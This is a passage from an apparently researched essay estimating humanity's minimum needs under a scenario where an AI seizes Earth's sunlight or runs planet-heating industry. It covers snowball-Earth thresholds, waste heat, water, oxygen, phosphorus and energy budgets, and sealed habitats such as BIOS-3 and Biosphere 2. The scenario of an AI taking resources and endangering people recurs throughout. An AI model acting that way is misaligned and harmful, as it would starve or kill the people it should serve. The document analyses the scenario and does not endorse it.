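The range for the sensitivity gives a cooling of 1.3 to 2.5 °C, but satellite data cast doubt on the lower end. CICERO's *Observed trend in Earth energy imbalance may provide a constraint* (2025), a notice from a Norwegian climate research centre, describes a comparison of 37 climate models with measurements since 2001 of the energy Earth absorbs and emits. Models with a sensitivity below 2.5 °C could not reproduce the measurements, which suggests a cooling of at least 1.5 °C. The notice gives the UN climate panel's best estimate of the sensitivity as 3 °C, which would mean a cooling of 1.8 °C.

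A loss of 1 percent would not be a catastrophe in itself. It would remove 2.4 watts per square metre, roughly cancelling the heating from human greenhouse gases, which Balbi and Lingam put at 2.7. The harm from a small loss would depend largely on how quickly it came and whether farmers could adapt. But by the same conversion, a 4 percent loss would cool Earth by about 7 °C. At the coldest point of the last ice age, Earth was about 6 °C colder than just before the industrial era.

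### How much dimming would freeze the oceans

The straight-line conversion fails for larger losses of sunlight because ice amplifies the cooling. Open sea absorbs most of the light that falls on it, while fresh snow on sea ice reflects up to 85 percent. As the planet cools, ice spreads and reflects more sunlight, which cools the planet further. Past a certain point, the ice advances to the equator even if sunlight dims no further. Climate scientists call the result a snowball Earth. Rocks left by glaciers in what were then the tropics suggest that this has happened more than once, most recently more than 600 million years ago.

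Several groups have used climate models to estimate how much dimming would make Earth freeze over with its present continents. These models divide the atmosphere and ocean into a three-dimensional grid and calculate winds, currents, clouds and sea ice. Voigt and Marotzke (2009), in *The transition from the present-day climate to a modern Snowball Earth*, suddenly reduced the sunlight in a German model and found the threshold between 91 and 94 percent of today's level. Yang, Peltier and Hu (2012), in *The initiation of modern soft and hard Snowball Earth climates in CCSM4*, compared two versions of an American model. The newer version froze after a slightly smaller loss of sunlight, mainly because it treats the reflectivity of snow and sea ice more realistically.

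The most recent and least reassuring result comes from *Climate and ocean circulation changes toward a modern snowball Earth* (Obase, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), which used a Japanese climate model called MIROC4m. The model's oceans froze over completely after about 1,330 years with 94 percent of today's sunlight, and after 430 years with 91 percent.

| Climate model | Loss of sunlight that freezes the oceans | Study |
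|---|---|---|
| CCSM3 | 10 to 10.5 percent | Yang and colleagues |
| CCSM4 | 8 to 9 percent | Yang and colleagues |
| ECHAM5/MPI-OM | between 6 and 9 percent | Voigt and Marotzke |
| MIROC4m | 6 percent or less | Obase and colleagues |

MIROC4m may freeze too easily, because its snow is very reflective in the cold and it leaves out the darkening of snow and ice as they age. On the other hand, Obase and colleagues kept the ice sheets on land at their present size, although growing ice sheets would reflect more light. They also held carbon dioxide at its preindustrial level of 285 parts per million. In other studies that they cite, a cooling ocean absorbed enough carbon dioxide to lower its concentration by 50 to 150 parts per million, which would let a smaller loss of sunlight freeze the planet. Yang and colleagues found that a 6 percent loss of sunlight was enough to freeze CCSM4 if carbon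 dioxide fell to between 70 and 100 parts per million.

Today's air has about 430 parts per million of carbon dioxide. The extra carbon dioxide adds about as much heat as 1 percent more sunlight, so as long as it stayed in the air, Earth could lose roughly one percentage point more sunlight before reaching each threshold in the table. Even so, losing 10 percent of sunlight would freeze the oceans in most of these models.

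Even if Earth did not freeze over completely, farming might still be impossible. Yang and colleagues found stable climates, which they call soft snowballs, in which sea ice covers 60 to 65 percent of the ocean and snow lies all year on land at low latitudes. Obase and colleagues simulated Earth with 96 percent of today's sunlight. After 2,000 years, the oceans had not frozen over, but sea ice had expanded to about 20 percent and was still spreading slowly, and parts of the continents had snow that never melted.

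The oceans delay the freeze because they hold so much heat. *Present-day and ice-covered equilibrium states in a comprehensive climate model* describes a simulation of the extreme case, in which ice covered the whole planet within 15 years of sunlight being cut almost to zero. Crops would die long before that, since they stop growing in the dark whatever the temperature.

When the modellers restored full sunlight, the planet stayed frozen. According to the balance equation, an ice-covered Earth that reflected 65 percent of its sunlight instead of 29 would average only about 241 kelvins (−32 °C) under full sunlight, far too cold to melt the ice. In the modellers' simulation, the ice broke up with 100 times today's carbon dioxide, but not with ten times. *Interaction between vegetation and Snowball phases in the late Proterozoic Earth* (2026) uses a much simpler model, in which a planet that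 starts frozen also stays frozen under today's sunlight. An AI that took most of Earth's light for a few decades could therefore not undo the damage by giving the light back.

### Too much heat

An AI could leave every ray of sunlight alone and still make the planet unlivable by running too much industry on it. Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat, including the electricity that computers use. Balbi and Lingam add this waste heat to the left side of the balance equation. The world's energy use in 2022 averaged about 20 terawatts, which comes to only 0.04 watts for each square metre of Earth's surface. At a hundred times that rate the effect would be large:

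2,000 terawatts ÷ 510 million square kilometres ≈ 3.9 watts per square metre

That is as much as doubling carbon dioxide adds, so Cooper and colleagues' estimate implies 2.8 °C of warming on top of any from greenhouse gases. Yet 2,000 terawatts is only a little over 1 percent of the sunlight Earth intercepts. It is a reasonable ceiling for industry on a planet where billions of people live in the open, though nothing sudden happens at that level.

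Balbi and Lingam's own formula gives only about 1.2 °C of warming for the same power, because it leaves out feedbacks. They checked it against detailed climate simulations of regions where industry released 1.2 watts per square metre. The formula gave 0.36 °C of warming, while the simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54 °C. Their estimates are therefore likely to be low, as they acknowledge.

In one set of ecological models, a rapid rise of about 6 °C collapsed biodiversity worldwide. A rise of 12 °C could make large parts of Earth too hot for people and most other mammals. If doubling carbon dioxide warms Earth by 2.8 °C, industry would cause the 6 °C rise at about 4,300 terawatts, or 2.5 percent of the sunlight Earth intercepts, and the 12 °C rise at about 8,500 terawatts, or 5 percent.

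Growth could reach the ceiling sooner than the factor of a hundred suggests. Energy use has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1800 and would take 233 years to increase a hundredfold at that rate. An automated industry that doubled its energy use every year would take less than seven years.

How much power use heats the planet depends on the source. Nuclear reactors and fossil fuels release heat that would otherwise have stayed locked up, and power beamed down from space also adds heat. Solar panels on the ground mostly use sunlight that Earth would have absorbed anyway, and they add heat only because they are darker than whatever they cover. Balbi and Lingam calculate that perfectly black panels that turned all their light into power would heat the planet by about 30 percent as much as reactors of the same output. Real panels would add more heat because they need a larger area for the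 same power.

Solar panels would also take up land. If they turned 20 percent of the sunlight into electricity and had no gaps between them, producing 2,000 terawatts would require about 55 million square kilometres of panels, more than a third of all land. An AI that kept its industry on Earth could avoid much of the warming by using them, but it would compete with people for farmland.

### Staying within the band

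To keep the average temperature of an open Earth within 2 °C of today's, the planet's total heat supply must stay within about 1.2 percent of its present level, or some 1,400 terawatts in either direction. The species could survive swings too wide for everyone now alive to be fed. Hunter-gatherers lived through the last ice age, but there were probably no more than a few million of them.

A small share of sunlight cannot keep the planet in that band. Suppose an AI left Earth 1 percent of its sunlight, or about 1,700 terawatts. That is about 2,000 times what people's bodies use, but everyone outdoors would die because, by the fourth-root rule, the surface would cool towards 91 kelvins (−182 °C), close to the temperature at which oxygen turns to liquid.

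An AI that wanted to keep people alive could widen the band by putting a shade between Earth and the Sun to offset the heat from its industry. To cancel 2,000 terawatts, the shade would have to block 1.6 percent of the sunlight and cover at least 2 million square kilometres, about the size of Mexico. The average temperature would stay the same, but rainfall and regional temperatures could still shift because waste heat and sunlight warm different places. Crops would lose a little light. Offsetting 10,000 terawatts would require blocking about 8 percent of the sunlight, and if the industry then stopped while the shade stayed in place, the planet would be near the freezing thresholds.

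Greenhouse gases could keep a dimmer planet warm. Each doubling of carbon dioxide offsets a loss of about 1.6 percent of sunlight. Offsetting a 10 percent loss would take roughly six doublings, bringing carbon dioxide to about 2 percent of the air, four times the usual workplace limit. Some fluorine-based gases trap thousands of times more heat per kilogram than carbon dioxide, so an AI could use those instead without making the air hard to breathe.

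If the AI took nearly all the sunlight, it would have to warm Earth another way. The planet must absorb about 123,000 terawatts to stay at its present temperature, so mirrors would have to send back that much sunlight even if none of it reflected away. Lamps or heaters would need to release the same amount. It would be simpler to leave a gap in a Dyson swarm for ordinary sunlight to pass through.

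Wind would make it hard to keep only one region warm while the rest of the planet cooled. Without wind, a region of a million square kilometres, about the area of Egypt, would need only the 340 terawatts of sunlight that arrive above it, or 0.2 percent of what Earth intercepts. But a wind of 10 metres per second crosses a region 1,000 kilometres wide in about 28 hours. The air above each square metre weighs about 10 tonnes and takes some 10 million joules to warm by 1 °C. If the incoming air were 40 °C too cold, warming all of it as it crossed would take about 4,000 watts per square metre. Warming only the lowest tenth of the air would take 400 watts per square metre, which is more than the average sunlight at the top of the atmosphere.

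These figures are rough, and the energy needed per square metre falls as the region grows. A region five times as wide would need about a fifth as much per square metre, but it would have 25 times the area. Water would also be scarce, because frozen oceans supply little rain. In one of Obase and colleagues' runs, the middle latitudes of the frozen planet gained only about 10 millimetres of water a year after evaporation. Summers would be warmer than the averages suggest. Bare ground in the north of the simulated planet rose above 0 °C, but it got almost no rain for plants to grow.

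A roof and walls would stop the wind from carrying heat away and keep water in. People inside could live on far less power than an open region needs, if the building also supplied their air, water and food.

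## Water, air, materials and energy other than food

People also need water to drink and wash in, oxygen, shelter, and the chemical elements that make up their bodies and crops. Some of these come from flows that nature renews, such as rain, and others from stocks, such as phosphate rock. The useful figure is the share of each year's supply that people take for a flow, and how long the supply would last for a stock. How long a stock lasts depends on whether people can reuse the material.

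### Water

*Basic Water Requirements for Human Activities* (Gleick, 1996) puts the minimum water needed for survival in a temperate climate at about three litres a day. It cites a US National Academy of Sciences estimate of 1 to 1.5 millilitres per kilocalorie of food, or 2.1 to 3.2 litres for someone who eats 2,100 kilocalories. People need more in hot climates, where a 70-kilogram person sweats four to six litres a day. The World Health Organization's *Domestic water quantity, service level and health* (Howard, Bartram and colleagues, 2020) recommends 5.3 litres a day, which is enough even for the group that needs the most, breastfeeding women doing moderate work in fairly hot weather.

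Gleick proposed that governments guarantee everyone 50 litres of water a day: 5 for drinking, 20 for sanitation, 15 for bathing and 10 for preparing food. Some of this is for health and comfort rather than bare survival, as some toilets need no water. In newer guidance, Howard and colleagues judge that about 20 litres usually covers drinking, cooking, and washing hands and food, and that about 50 also allows bathing and laundry at home. Even 50 may not be enough for the extra washing needed during an outbreak of disease.

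Crops need far more water than households do, because water evaporates through the leaf pores that plants open to take in carbon dioxide. *Identifying the safe operating space for food systems* (te Wierik, DeClerck and colleagues, 2025) reports that irrigation uses up 1,200 to 1,800 cubic kilometres of water a year and that farmland also uses about 7,000 cubic kilometres of rain stored in the soil. Divided among 8.2 billion people, this is about 1,000 cubic metres each a year, or roughly 2,800 litres a day. That is more than 50 times the basic domestic need and about 900 times what a person drinks.

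Estimates for 2000, when there were about 6.1 billion people, give a similar amount per person. *Water footprints and crop water use of 175 individual crops for 1990–2019* (Mialyk, Schyns and colleagues, 2024) cites a total of 6,700 cubic kilometres, or 87 percent of all the water people consumed. A separate model, described in *The green and blue crop water requirement WATNEEDS model*, gives 6,482 cubic kilometres.

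The amount depends heavily on diet. According to *The water use of Indian diets and socio-demographic factors*, the average South European diet takes 5,364 litres a day and a vegetarian one from the same region 3,176. A person living on wheat would need less still. In the WATNEEDS model, the world's wheat used 890 cubic kilometres of water on 214 million hectares, equivalent to a layer 0.415 metres deep. Water use per hectare changes much less over time than yields do, so the same depth can serve for the 730-square-metre wheat plot that feeds one person today:

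730 square metres × 0.415 metres ≈ 300 cubic metres a year

Even this is 16 times the 50 litres a day for domestic use.

Earth's water supply is large by comparison. Rivers and aquifers receive about 5,326 cubic metres of new fresh water per person each year, down from 5,719 a decade earlier (Global Issues, *UN sounds alarm over rising demands on water resources as scarcity increases*, 2025). Drinking takes about 0.02 percent of this, basic domestic use 0.3 percent and irrigation 3 to 4 percent. Crops also use rain that never reaches a river, so their total water use is better compared with all the rain and snow that falls on land, roughly 110,000 cubic kilometres a year. Crops use about 8 percent of that.

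Some regions are short of water despite these averages, because water is heavy and costly to move. The Food and Agriculture Organization's *AQUASTAT water data snapshot 2025* (2025) reports that pressure on supplies is rising in regions where water is already scarce. Kuwait, Qatar and Yemen are among the countries with the least water per person. Irrigation worldwide uses up less than the 2,000 cubic kilometres of river and groundwater a year that te Wierik and colleagues set as the safe global limit for food production. But farmers in some river basins together withdraw about 1,000 cubic kilometres more than those rivers can lose without harm to their ecosystems.

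Distance also affects how much water people use within a village. Howard and colleagues found that people who must spend more than half an hour fetching water may collect less than the 5.3 litres they need to drink. Those with a tap at home use about 50 litres.

Purity also limits how much water people can use. Only about 2.5 percent of Earth's water is fresh, and most of that is ice, according to *Wetting mechanism and morphological adaptation*. Fresh water can still carry disease. In the 1990s, dirty water and poor sanitation killed an estimated five to ten million people a year, most of them small children, although the world as a whole had plenty of water.

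Energy can overcome both limits. A modern plant uses about 3.5 kilowatt-hours to desalinate a cubic metre of seawater, so 50 litres a day would require only about 7 watts per person. Desalinating 1,000 cubic metres a year for crops would take 400 watts, four times a person's metabolic power. Pumping the water to farms 1,000 metres above the sea would add at least 2.7 kilowatt-hours per cubic metre. On an open Earth, sunlight removes the salt and lifts the water by evaporating it from the sea.

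### Air

A person needs about 0.84 kilograms of oxygen a day, according to O’Sullivan, Kohl and colleagues (2026), in *Review of carbon dioxide removal and recycling in space*, or 307 kilograms a year. Oxygen makes up 23 percent of the weight of the air, so over Earth's whole surface it comes to:

10,000 kilograms × 5.1 × 10^14 square metres × 0.23 ≈ 1.2 × 10^18 kilograms

If nothing replaced the oxygen and nothing but people used it, the supply would last:

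1.2 × 10^18 ÷ (8.2 billion × 307) ≈ 480,000 years

If nothing replaced the oxygen in the air, people would be in trouble well before they had breathed it all, but they would take about 120,000 years to use up a quarter of it. Breathing would then be about as hard as it is now at 2,400 metres above sea level. Burning fossil fuels uses more than ten times as much oxygen as people breathe, yet it barely changes the total within a human lifetime.

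Growing food replaces the oxygen people use. Plants release oxygen when they build sugars from carbon dioxide and water, and the body reverses that reaction when it uses the food. Breathing therefore adds no lasting carbon dioxide to the air as long as new crops take it up.

In an enclosed space, carbon dioxide becomes dangerous long before the oxygen runs out. Ordinary air is 21 percent oxygen but only 0.04 percent carbon dioxide. Each breath replaces oxygen with a slightly smaller volume of carbon dioxide, so breathing can multiply the carbon dioxide level while barely lowering the oxygen level. O'Sullivan and colleagues report that NASA limits the one-hour average carbon dioxide level in its spacecraft to 0.4 percent and that 4 percent is dangerous to life.

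A person in a sealed room of 50 cubic metres, about the size of a large bedroom, would breathe out roughly 1 kilogram of carbon dioxide a day, which takes up 0.54 cubic metres. The carbon dioxide would pass NASA's limit in about eight hours and reach 4 percent of the air in less than four days. The air would then still be about 16 percent oxygen, providing about as much oxygen per breath as the air on a mountain 2,000 metres high.

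This nearly happened on Apollo 13 in 1970, when three astronauts had to shelter in a lunar module whose air-cleaning system was meant for two. Carbon dioxide rose to 1.99 percent.

If people ate food made from coal and nothing took up the carbon dioxide they breathed out, its concentration in the atmosphere would reach 0.4 percent after about 9,000 years, when less than 2 percent of the oxygen would be gone. The climate would have changed drastically long before that.

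### The elements in bodies and crops

Human bodies make up about one part in 10^13 of Earth's mass. They consist mostly of oxygen, carbon, hydrogen and nitrogen, none of which is rare on Earth. Far more matter passes through a body than stays in it. According to O'Sullivan and colleagues, an 82-kilogram astronaut takes in 5.74 kilograms of oxygen, water and food a day, which adds up to more than 25 times the astronaut's weight each year. Nearly all of it leaves the body as breath, sweat and waste.

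Each harvest removes some elements from the soil that farmers have to replace. The most important are nitrogen, which is in all protein, and phosphorus, which is in bones, genes and the molecules that carry energy inside cells.

An adult who eats 54 grams of protein a day takes in about 3.2 kilograms of nitrogen a year. At that rate, everyone alive would take in 26 million tonnes a year, while the air holds about 3.9 million billion tonnes. But plants can't use nitrogen from the air until bacteria or a factory have combined it with other elements. A modern ammonia factory could do this for one person's 3.2 kilograms a year using about 4 watts on average.

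Farms use much more nitrogen than that because much of what they add never reaches the harvest. Te Wierik and colleagues put the yearly surplus at 119 million tonnes, more than four times the nitrogen in all the protein people need. Some of it washes into rivers and groundwater, and some escapes into the air as ammonia or nitrous oxide, a greenhouse gas.

Phosphorus is harder to replace, because there is hardly any in the air. Farmers depend on phosphate rock, most of which formed on the seabed over hundreds of millions of years. *Visualizing Alternative Phosphorus Scenarios for Future Food Security* (Neset, Cordell and colleagues, 2016) puts the world's reserves at 69 billion tonnes, with 72 percent in Morocco and Western Sahara. The estimate is uncertain and was only 16 billion tonnes before a revision in 2010. Reserves include only rock worth mining at current prices, so poorer deposits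 could add to them, but those would take more energy to use.

The world's phosphate rock reserves contain roughly 9 billion tonnes of phosphorus. An adult needs about 0.7 grams a day, which comes to 2.1 million tonnes a year for everyone alive. If all the phosphorus mined ended up in food, the reserves would last more than 4,000 years even without recycling. At the current mining rate of roughly 230 million tonnes of rock a year, they would last about 300 years.

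Most of that phosphorus is lost between the mine and the plate. Food production loses 7.2 million tonnes a year to rivers and lakes, more than the roughly 5.7 million tonnes in all human bodies. Neset and colleagues calculate that all human excreta contain only a fifth as much phosphorus as farmers add in mined fertiliser, so recycling sewage could replace only part of that fertiliser. To use much less phosphate rock, farmers would also have to reuse manure, crop residues and food waste and keep more phosphorus from washing off their fields. Eating fewer animal products would help too, because phosphorus is lost both in growing the feed and in raising the animals.

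### Energy for a decent life

Besides the energy in their food, people need energy to grow it, heat homes, pump water and run hospitals. *Providing decent living with minimum energy* (Millward-Hopkins, Steinberger and colleagues, 2020) estimates how little energy it would take to give everyone a decent standard of living in 2050.

They started from other researchers' list of basic material needs and set an amount for each. Every person gets 2,000 to 2,150 kilocalories of food a day, 15 square metres of housing, 50 litres of water a day and 4 kilograms of new clothing a year. Each household of four has a refrigerator and a laptop, and everyone over ten has a phone. People travel 5,000 to 15,000 kilometres a year, depending on how densely populated their country is. The list also includes schools and hospitals.

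The researchers then multiplied each amount by the energy it takes to provide it. Producing and delivering food, for example, takes about 3 kilojoules per kilocalorie:

2,100 kilocalories × 365 days × 3 kilojoules ≈ 2.3 gigajoules a year

A gigajoule is a billion joules, so this is about 73 watts, nearly as much as the energy in the food itself. All the items together average 15.3 gigajoules per person a year, or 485 watts. National figures range from 13 to 18.4 gigajoules, mainly because of differences in climate and travel. Food and transport take about 3 gigajoules each. At the average rate, 8.2 billion people would need 4 terawatts, or 23 millionths of the sunlight Earth intercepts. That is less than a quarter of the 18 terawatts people produced in 2019.

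The estimate assumes that everyone has the most efficient technology and that very well insulated homes replace all the world's housing. It also assumes that nobody uses more than the list allows, except where climate, age or distance requires it. With somewhat higher consumption and less advanced technology, Millward-Hopkins and colleagues get about 40 gigajoules a year per person, or 1,270 watts.

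Inequality also raises the energy needed. *Inequality can double the energy required to secure universal decent living* (Millward-Hopkins, 2022) uses an updated version of the model in which everyone has at least the decent minimum but some people consume more. When the gaps matched what people in surveys consider fair, total energy use rose by 40 percent. Larger gaps, though still smaller than today's, more than doubled it.

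The model counts energy as it reaches the user, so it leaves out losses in power stations. It also leaves out the energy in food and the surge in energy use from replacing the world's buildings within a few years. Millward-Hopkins and colleagues warn that such models tend to underestimate because researchers are more likely to forget an essential item than to count it twice. *Energy requirements for securing wellbeing in Switzerland* gives the range of recent estimates as about 10 to 30 gigajoules, or 320 to 950 watts.

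Survival can take much less energy. Foragers late in the Stone Age each used about 5 gigajoules a year, or 160 watts, including their food and the wood they cooked it with. But foraging could feed less than 1 percent of the people now alive.

### Materials for a decent life

Vélez-Henao and Pauliuk (2023), in *Material Requirements of Decent Living Standards*, used much the same list, plus shared buildings such as shops, offices and sports halls, to estimate how much material a decent life takes. They used a database of industrial processes to trace each item back to the mine, quarry or field, counting the waste rock that miners move and the parts of crops that farmers leave behind.

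A decent life takes about 6 tonnes of material per person each year, of which food accounts for 39 percent and transport for 26 percent. The total ranged from 3 to 14 tonnes across more than 6,000 combinations of lifestyle and technology. It is lowest when people live in wooden apartment buildings, eat a vegan diet based on potatoes and drive less, and highest when they live in concrete towers, eat meat and rice and drive electric cars, which take more metal to make.

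People also need things that last for years. Vélez-Henao and Pauliuk estimate 32 tonnes per person for buildings, vehicles and appliances, and another 11 for the roads, factories and power stations that support them. Buildings account for 98 percent of the 32 tonnes. For 8.2 billion people, 43 tonnes each would total about 350 billion tonnes, which is more than 600 times the mass of their bodies but only 6 parts in 10^11 of Earth's mass.

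The true requirement is probably somewhat higher, because the estimate leaves out hospital beds, school desks, computer servers and the work of putting up and demolishing buildings. Much of the data on food and water comes from Europe, so it may not fit other regions well.

The original paper compared its result with national figures that used a different measure. *Correction to "Material Requirements of Decent Living Standards"* (Vélez-Henao and Pauliuk, 2024) replaces this with a comparison that leaves out waste rock and crop residues. By that measure, a decent life takes about 5 tonnes of materials per person a year, compared with actual consumption of 19 tonnes in Germany, 22 in China and 30 in the United States.

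### The whole budget

The table gives the needs of 8.2 billion people. The crop water figure is what farms use now, and the nitrogen and phosphorus figures cover only what people need to eat.

| Need | Per person | For everyone | What Earth has | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drinking water | 3 litres a day | 9 cubic kilometres a year | 43,700 cubic kilometres a year in rivers and aquifers | 0.02 percent |
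| Basic domestic water | 50 litres a day | 150 cubic kilometres a year | The same | 0.3 percent |
| Crop water | 1,000 cubic metres a year | 8,500 cubic kilometres a year | 110,000 cubic kilometres a year of rain and snow on land | 8 percent |
| Oxygen | 0.84 kilograms a day | 2.5 billion tonnes a year | 1.2 × 10^15 tonnes in the air | 2 parts in a million each year |
| Nitrogen in protein | 3.2 kilograms a year | 26 million tonnes a year | 3.9 × 10^15 tonnes in the air | 7 parts in a billion each year |
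| Phosphorus in food | 0.26 kilograms a year | 2.1 million tonnes a year | About 9 billion tonnes in reserves | 0.02 percent each year |
| Human bodies | 65 kilograms | 530 million tonnes | 6 × 10^21 tonnes, Earth's mass | 9 parts in 10^14 |
| Buildings, roads and goods | 43 tonnes | 350 billion tonnes | The same | 6 parts in 10^11 |
| Energy besides food | 485 watts | 4 terawatts | 174,000 terawatts of intercepted sunlight | 23 parts in a million |

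### Using things once or many times

Living things and ordinary industry rearrange atoms without destroying them. When people use up a material, they scatter it, mix it with other things or lock it into a form they can't easily use. The phosphorus that farms lose still exists, but it lies in river mud and on the seabed, and collecting it would take a great deal of energy. How much new material people need over a long period therefore depends mostly on how much they lose:

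total material needed = stock in use + yearly replacement × share lost × number of years

Vélez-Henao and Pauliuk allow each person 1,067 kilograms of steel for housing, in buildings that last 80 years, so builders must replace about 13 kilograms a year. Without recycling, one person's housing would use about 14 tonnes of steel over 1,000 years. If builders recovered 90 percent of the old steel, 2.4 tonnes would be enough.

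On an open Earth, water that evaporates from a field soon falls again as rain, so nobody has to recycle it. In an enclosure, machines or plants have to do the recycling, and they may handle one substance better than another. The International Space Station recovers about 98 percent of its water but vents the carbon dioxide it captures, losing both carbon and oxygen.

Fuel differs from the other materials because people burn it for its energy. Fossil fuels make up about 28 percent of the material in Vélez-Henao and Pauliuk's estimate. A power plant could capture the carbon from burnt coal and turn it back into fuel, but this would take more energy than burning the coal released. Waste heat is close to the temperature of its surroundings, so it can do almost no further work. Recycling can make a fixed stock of matter last a very long time, but people need a continuous supply of new energy.

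## Living in sealed habitats, and in smaller numbers

If the climate outside became too cold or too hot for crops, people could survive only in sealed habitats, which make their own air, water and food. A sealed habitat needs less land than open fields and can run without natural sunlight. But machines have to do the work that the Sun, the oceans and the soil do outdoors, and somebody has to power and repair them.

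### How a sealed habitat recycles

A sealed habitat has to turn people's waste back into air, water and food. Each day, one person needs about 640 grams of dry food and produces about 1,630 grams of urine and 90 grams of faeces, as well as carbon dioxide and water vapour, according to Ellery (2021), in *Supplementing Closed Ecological Life Support Systems with In-Situ Resources on the Moon*.

Plants take up carbon dioxide and give off oxygen. Their leaves also release water vapour, which machines condense and filter for drinking. People eat the edible part of each plant, often no more than half. Microbes or a furnace then break down the straw, faeces and kitchen waste, which returns carbon dioxide to the air and frees minerals for the next crop. Urine contains 85 percent of the nitrogen that a habitat could recover, according to *Development of Nitrogen Recycling Strategies for Bioregenerative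 Life Support Systems in Space* (Verbeelen, Leys and colleagues, 2021).

With enough energy this loop could in principle run indefinitely, but it is hard to keep in balance from day to day. People breathe out about nine litres of carbon dioxide for every ten litres of oxygen they use, while most crops exchange the two gases almost one for one. Oil-rich crops release extra oxygen, which helps close the gap. Straw also upsets the balance, because it holds carbon until somebody burns it or lets it rot, which uses up oxygen all at once.

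### BIOS-3

Soviet scientists built BIOS-3 underground in the Siberian city of Krasnoyarsk in 1972. In *Bios-3*, Salisbury, Gitelson and Lisovsky (1997) describe it as a welded steel box, 14 metres by 9, with one compartment for the crew and three for plants or tanks of algae. Three people lived in it for six months in 1972–73. Another three went in for four months in 1976–77, though one left early. Two men stayed for five months in 1983–84.

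The two men had 63 square metres of crops, mostly wheat and chufa, a sedge with oily tubers. The plants and machines recycled all their oxygen and water. Freeze-dried meat came in through an airlock once a month. The scientists hardly considered a vegetarian crew, because they thought Siberians had to have meat.

Published figures for the share of their food that BIOS-3 crews grew range from 48 to 93 percent, partly because the figures cover different runs. The supply figures in Salisbury and colleagues' paper imply about 77 percent by dry weight. The 93 percent figure comes from Gitelson and Lisovsky (2008), in *Creation of Closed Ecological Life Support Systems*.

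Recycling in BIOS-3 reduced the supplies each person needed from 13.1 kilograms a day to 0.6, so the habitat was about 95 percent closed by weight. This figure overstates its self-sufficiency because water and oxygen made up 93 percent of the original weight. A habitat that recycled only those two and grew no food would have been 93 percent closed. In the last run, BIOS-3 kept only about a fifth of its minerals. The crew dried and stored their faeces, and never returned the ash from burnt straw to the plants.

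Trace contaminants could also build up. During the 1976–77 run, nickel, aluminium, chromium and lead rose to 10 to 20 times their starting levels in the plants and the water that fed them. The metals came from solder, new steel and filters. They did no visible harm, and the builders solved the problem by changing the materials. Carbon dioxide in the same run ranged from 0.5 percent to just over 2 percent, above NASA's present limit of 0.4 percent, but the crew stayed healthy.

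### Biosphere 2

Biosphere 2, a private project in the Arizona desert, was far larger. Eight people lived under its glass from September 1991 to September 1993, with 3,800 species of plants and animals. It cost 150 million dollars and covered 12,700 square metres, including a small rainforest, a savanna and an ocean. Its farm took up 2,500 square metres, about 310 per person. The crew spent most of their time growing food but still didn't have enough, and each lost about 10 kilograms at first.

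Oxygen fell from 21 percent of the air to 14 percent in 16 months. At sea level, that would give people about as much oxygen per breath as they get on a mountain 3,300 metres high. O'Sullivan and colleagues explain that microbes in the rich soil were using oxygen to break down dead plants. The living plants should have been able to replace that oxygen using the carbon dioxide the microbes released, but much of the carbon dioxide reacted with the concrete walls to form calcium carbonate. The operators had to pump in oxygen from outside.

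The building leaked only about 10 percent of its air a year. Fresh air would have hidden the problem in a leakier building, so short tests in imperfectly sealed rooms provide little evidence about whether a habitat can last.

Mark Nelson, one of the eight people who lived in Biosphere 2, points out that small habitats also have tiny stores of air, soil and water compared with Earth's, so their chemistry changes much faster. Breathing alone would use up the oxygen in Earth's air in about 480,000 years. It would take eight people nearly 20 years to do the same in Biosphere 2, and three people five weeks in BIOS-3. Biosphere 2's reserve still proved too small, because the soil and concrete removed about five times as much oxygen as the crew breathed in the same period.

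### Lunar Palace 1

The most complete recent tests took place in Lunar Palace 1, a sealed laboratory at Beihang University in Beijing. In 2014, a crew of three lived there for 105 days with 69 square metres of crops. When three men were inside together early in the run, the plants could not absorb carbon dioxide as fast as the men exhaled it. The plants could balance the air for the one man and two women who stayed for the last 80 days.

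The difference was possible because the plants made only 9 percent more oxygen than the crew needed, 2,093 grams a day compared with 1,923. Three average astronauts, using 840 grams each, would have needed 2,520. A habitat therefore has to suit the size and activity of the people in it, and it needs a surplus for illness, crop failure and growing children.

The crew grew 55 percent of their food and raised some mealworms for protein. They recycled all their water and oxygen but recovered only 20.5 percent of the nitrogen in urine and broke down 41 percent of the solid waste, according to *How to establish a bioregenerative life support system for long-term crewed missions* (2016). People outside sent in 1,256 grams of food, salt and plant minerals a day and took out a similar weight of waste. Although the habitat was 97 percent closed by weight, a million people living the same way would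 need more than 150,000 tonnes of supplies a year.

*A case for supporting human long-term survival on the moon* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a longer run that began in May 2017 and lasted 370 days, though nobody stayed inside for all of it. According to *Microbiomes of air dust collected during the ground-based closed bioregenerative life support* (Yang, Fu and Liu, 2022), one group of four lived inside for the first 60 days, another four replaced them for 200, and the first group returned for the last 110.

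The crews grew all their plant foods, which made up 73 percent of their food by dry weight, on 120 square metres of crops. They broke down 67 percent of the solid waste, and overall closure reached 98.2 percent. Near the end, the researchers cut the power for a few hours at a time. Without light, the plants stopped taking up carbon dioxide, and its level rose by 250 to 310 parts per million an hour. At that rate it would pass NASA's limit in about half a day.

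*Positive mood-related gut microbiota in a long-term closed environment* (Hao, Meng and colleagues, 2023) calls this the longest and most closed experiment of its kind, although the Biosphere 2 crew stayed twice as long. China also ran a separate 180-day test in Shenzhen in 2016, which was less strict because the operators ventilated the cabins whenever oxygen fell below 19 percent (*Physiological Acclimatization of the Liver to 180-Day Isolation and the Mars Solar Day*).

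| Test | People at a time | Length | Crops per person (square metres) | Share of food grown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIOS-3, last run (1983–84) | 2 | 5 months | 32 | About 77 percent; estimates vary |
| Biosphere 2 (1991–93) | 8 | 2 years | 310 | Most of it, but too little at first |
| Lunar Palace 1 (2014) | 3 | 105 days | 23 | 55 percent |
| Shenzhen (2016) | 4 | 180 days | 65 | 55 percent |
| Lunar Palace 1 (2017–18) | 4 | 370 days | 30 | 73 percent |

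A few healthy adults can live in a sealed habitat for a year or two while people outside provide power, repairs and some of the food. Nobody has raised a child in one, and no crew has made its own lamps, pumps or medicines. The evidence is growing slowly. China had the only official programme pursuing a complete habitat of this kind in 2025, according to *Critical investments in bioregenerative life support systems for bioastronautics and sustainable lunar* (Porterfield, Tulodziecki and colleagues, 2025). NASA had demolished its test complex after its plans changed in 2004, and American plans for the Moon relied on food deliveries.

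Gitelson and Lisovsky expect machines to limit how long a habitat can last. Every breakdown in their years of experiments was technical. Their algae tank held about ten trillion cells, and a single survivor could have repopulated it, but someone has to repair a broken pump. Biosphere 2 is a reason not to rely too much on this, because its air became hard to breathe even though its pumps and seals worked.

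### Scaling up

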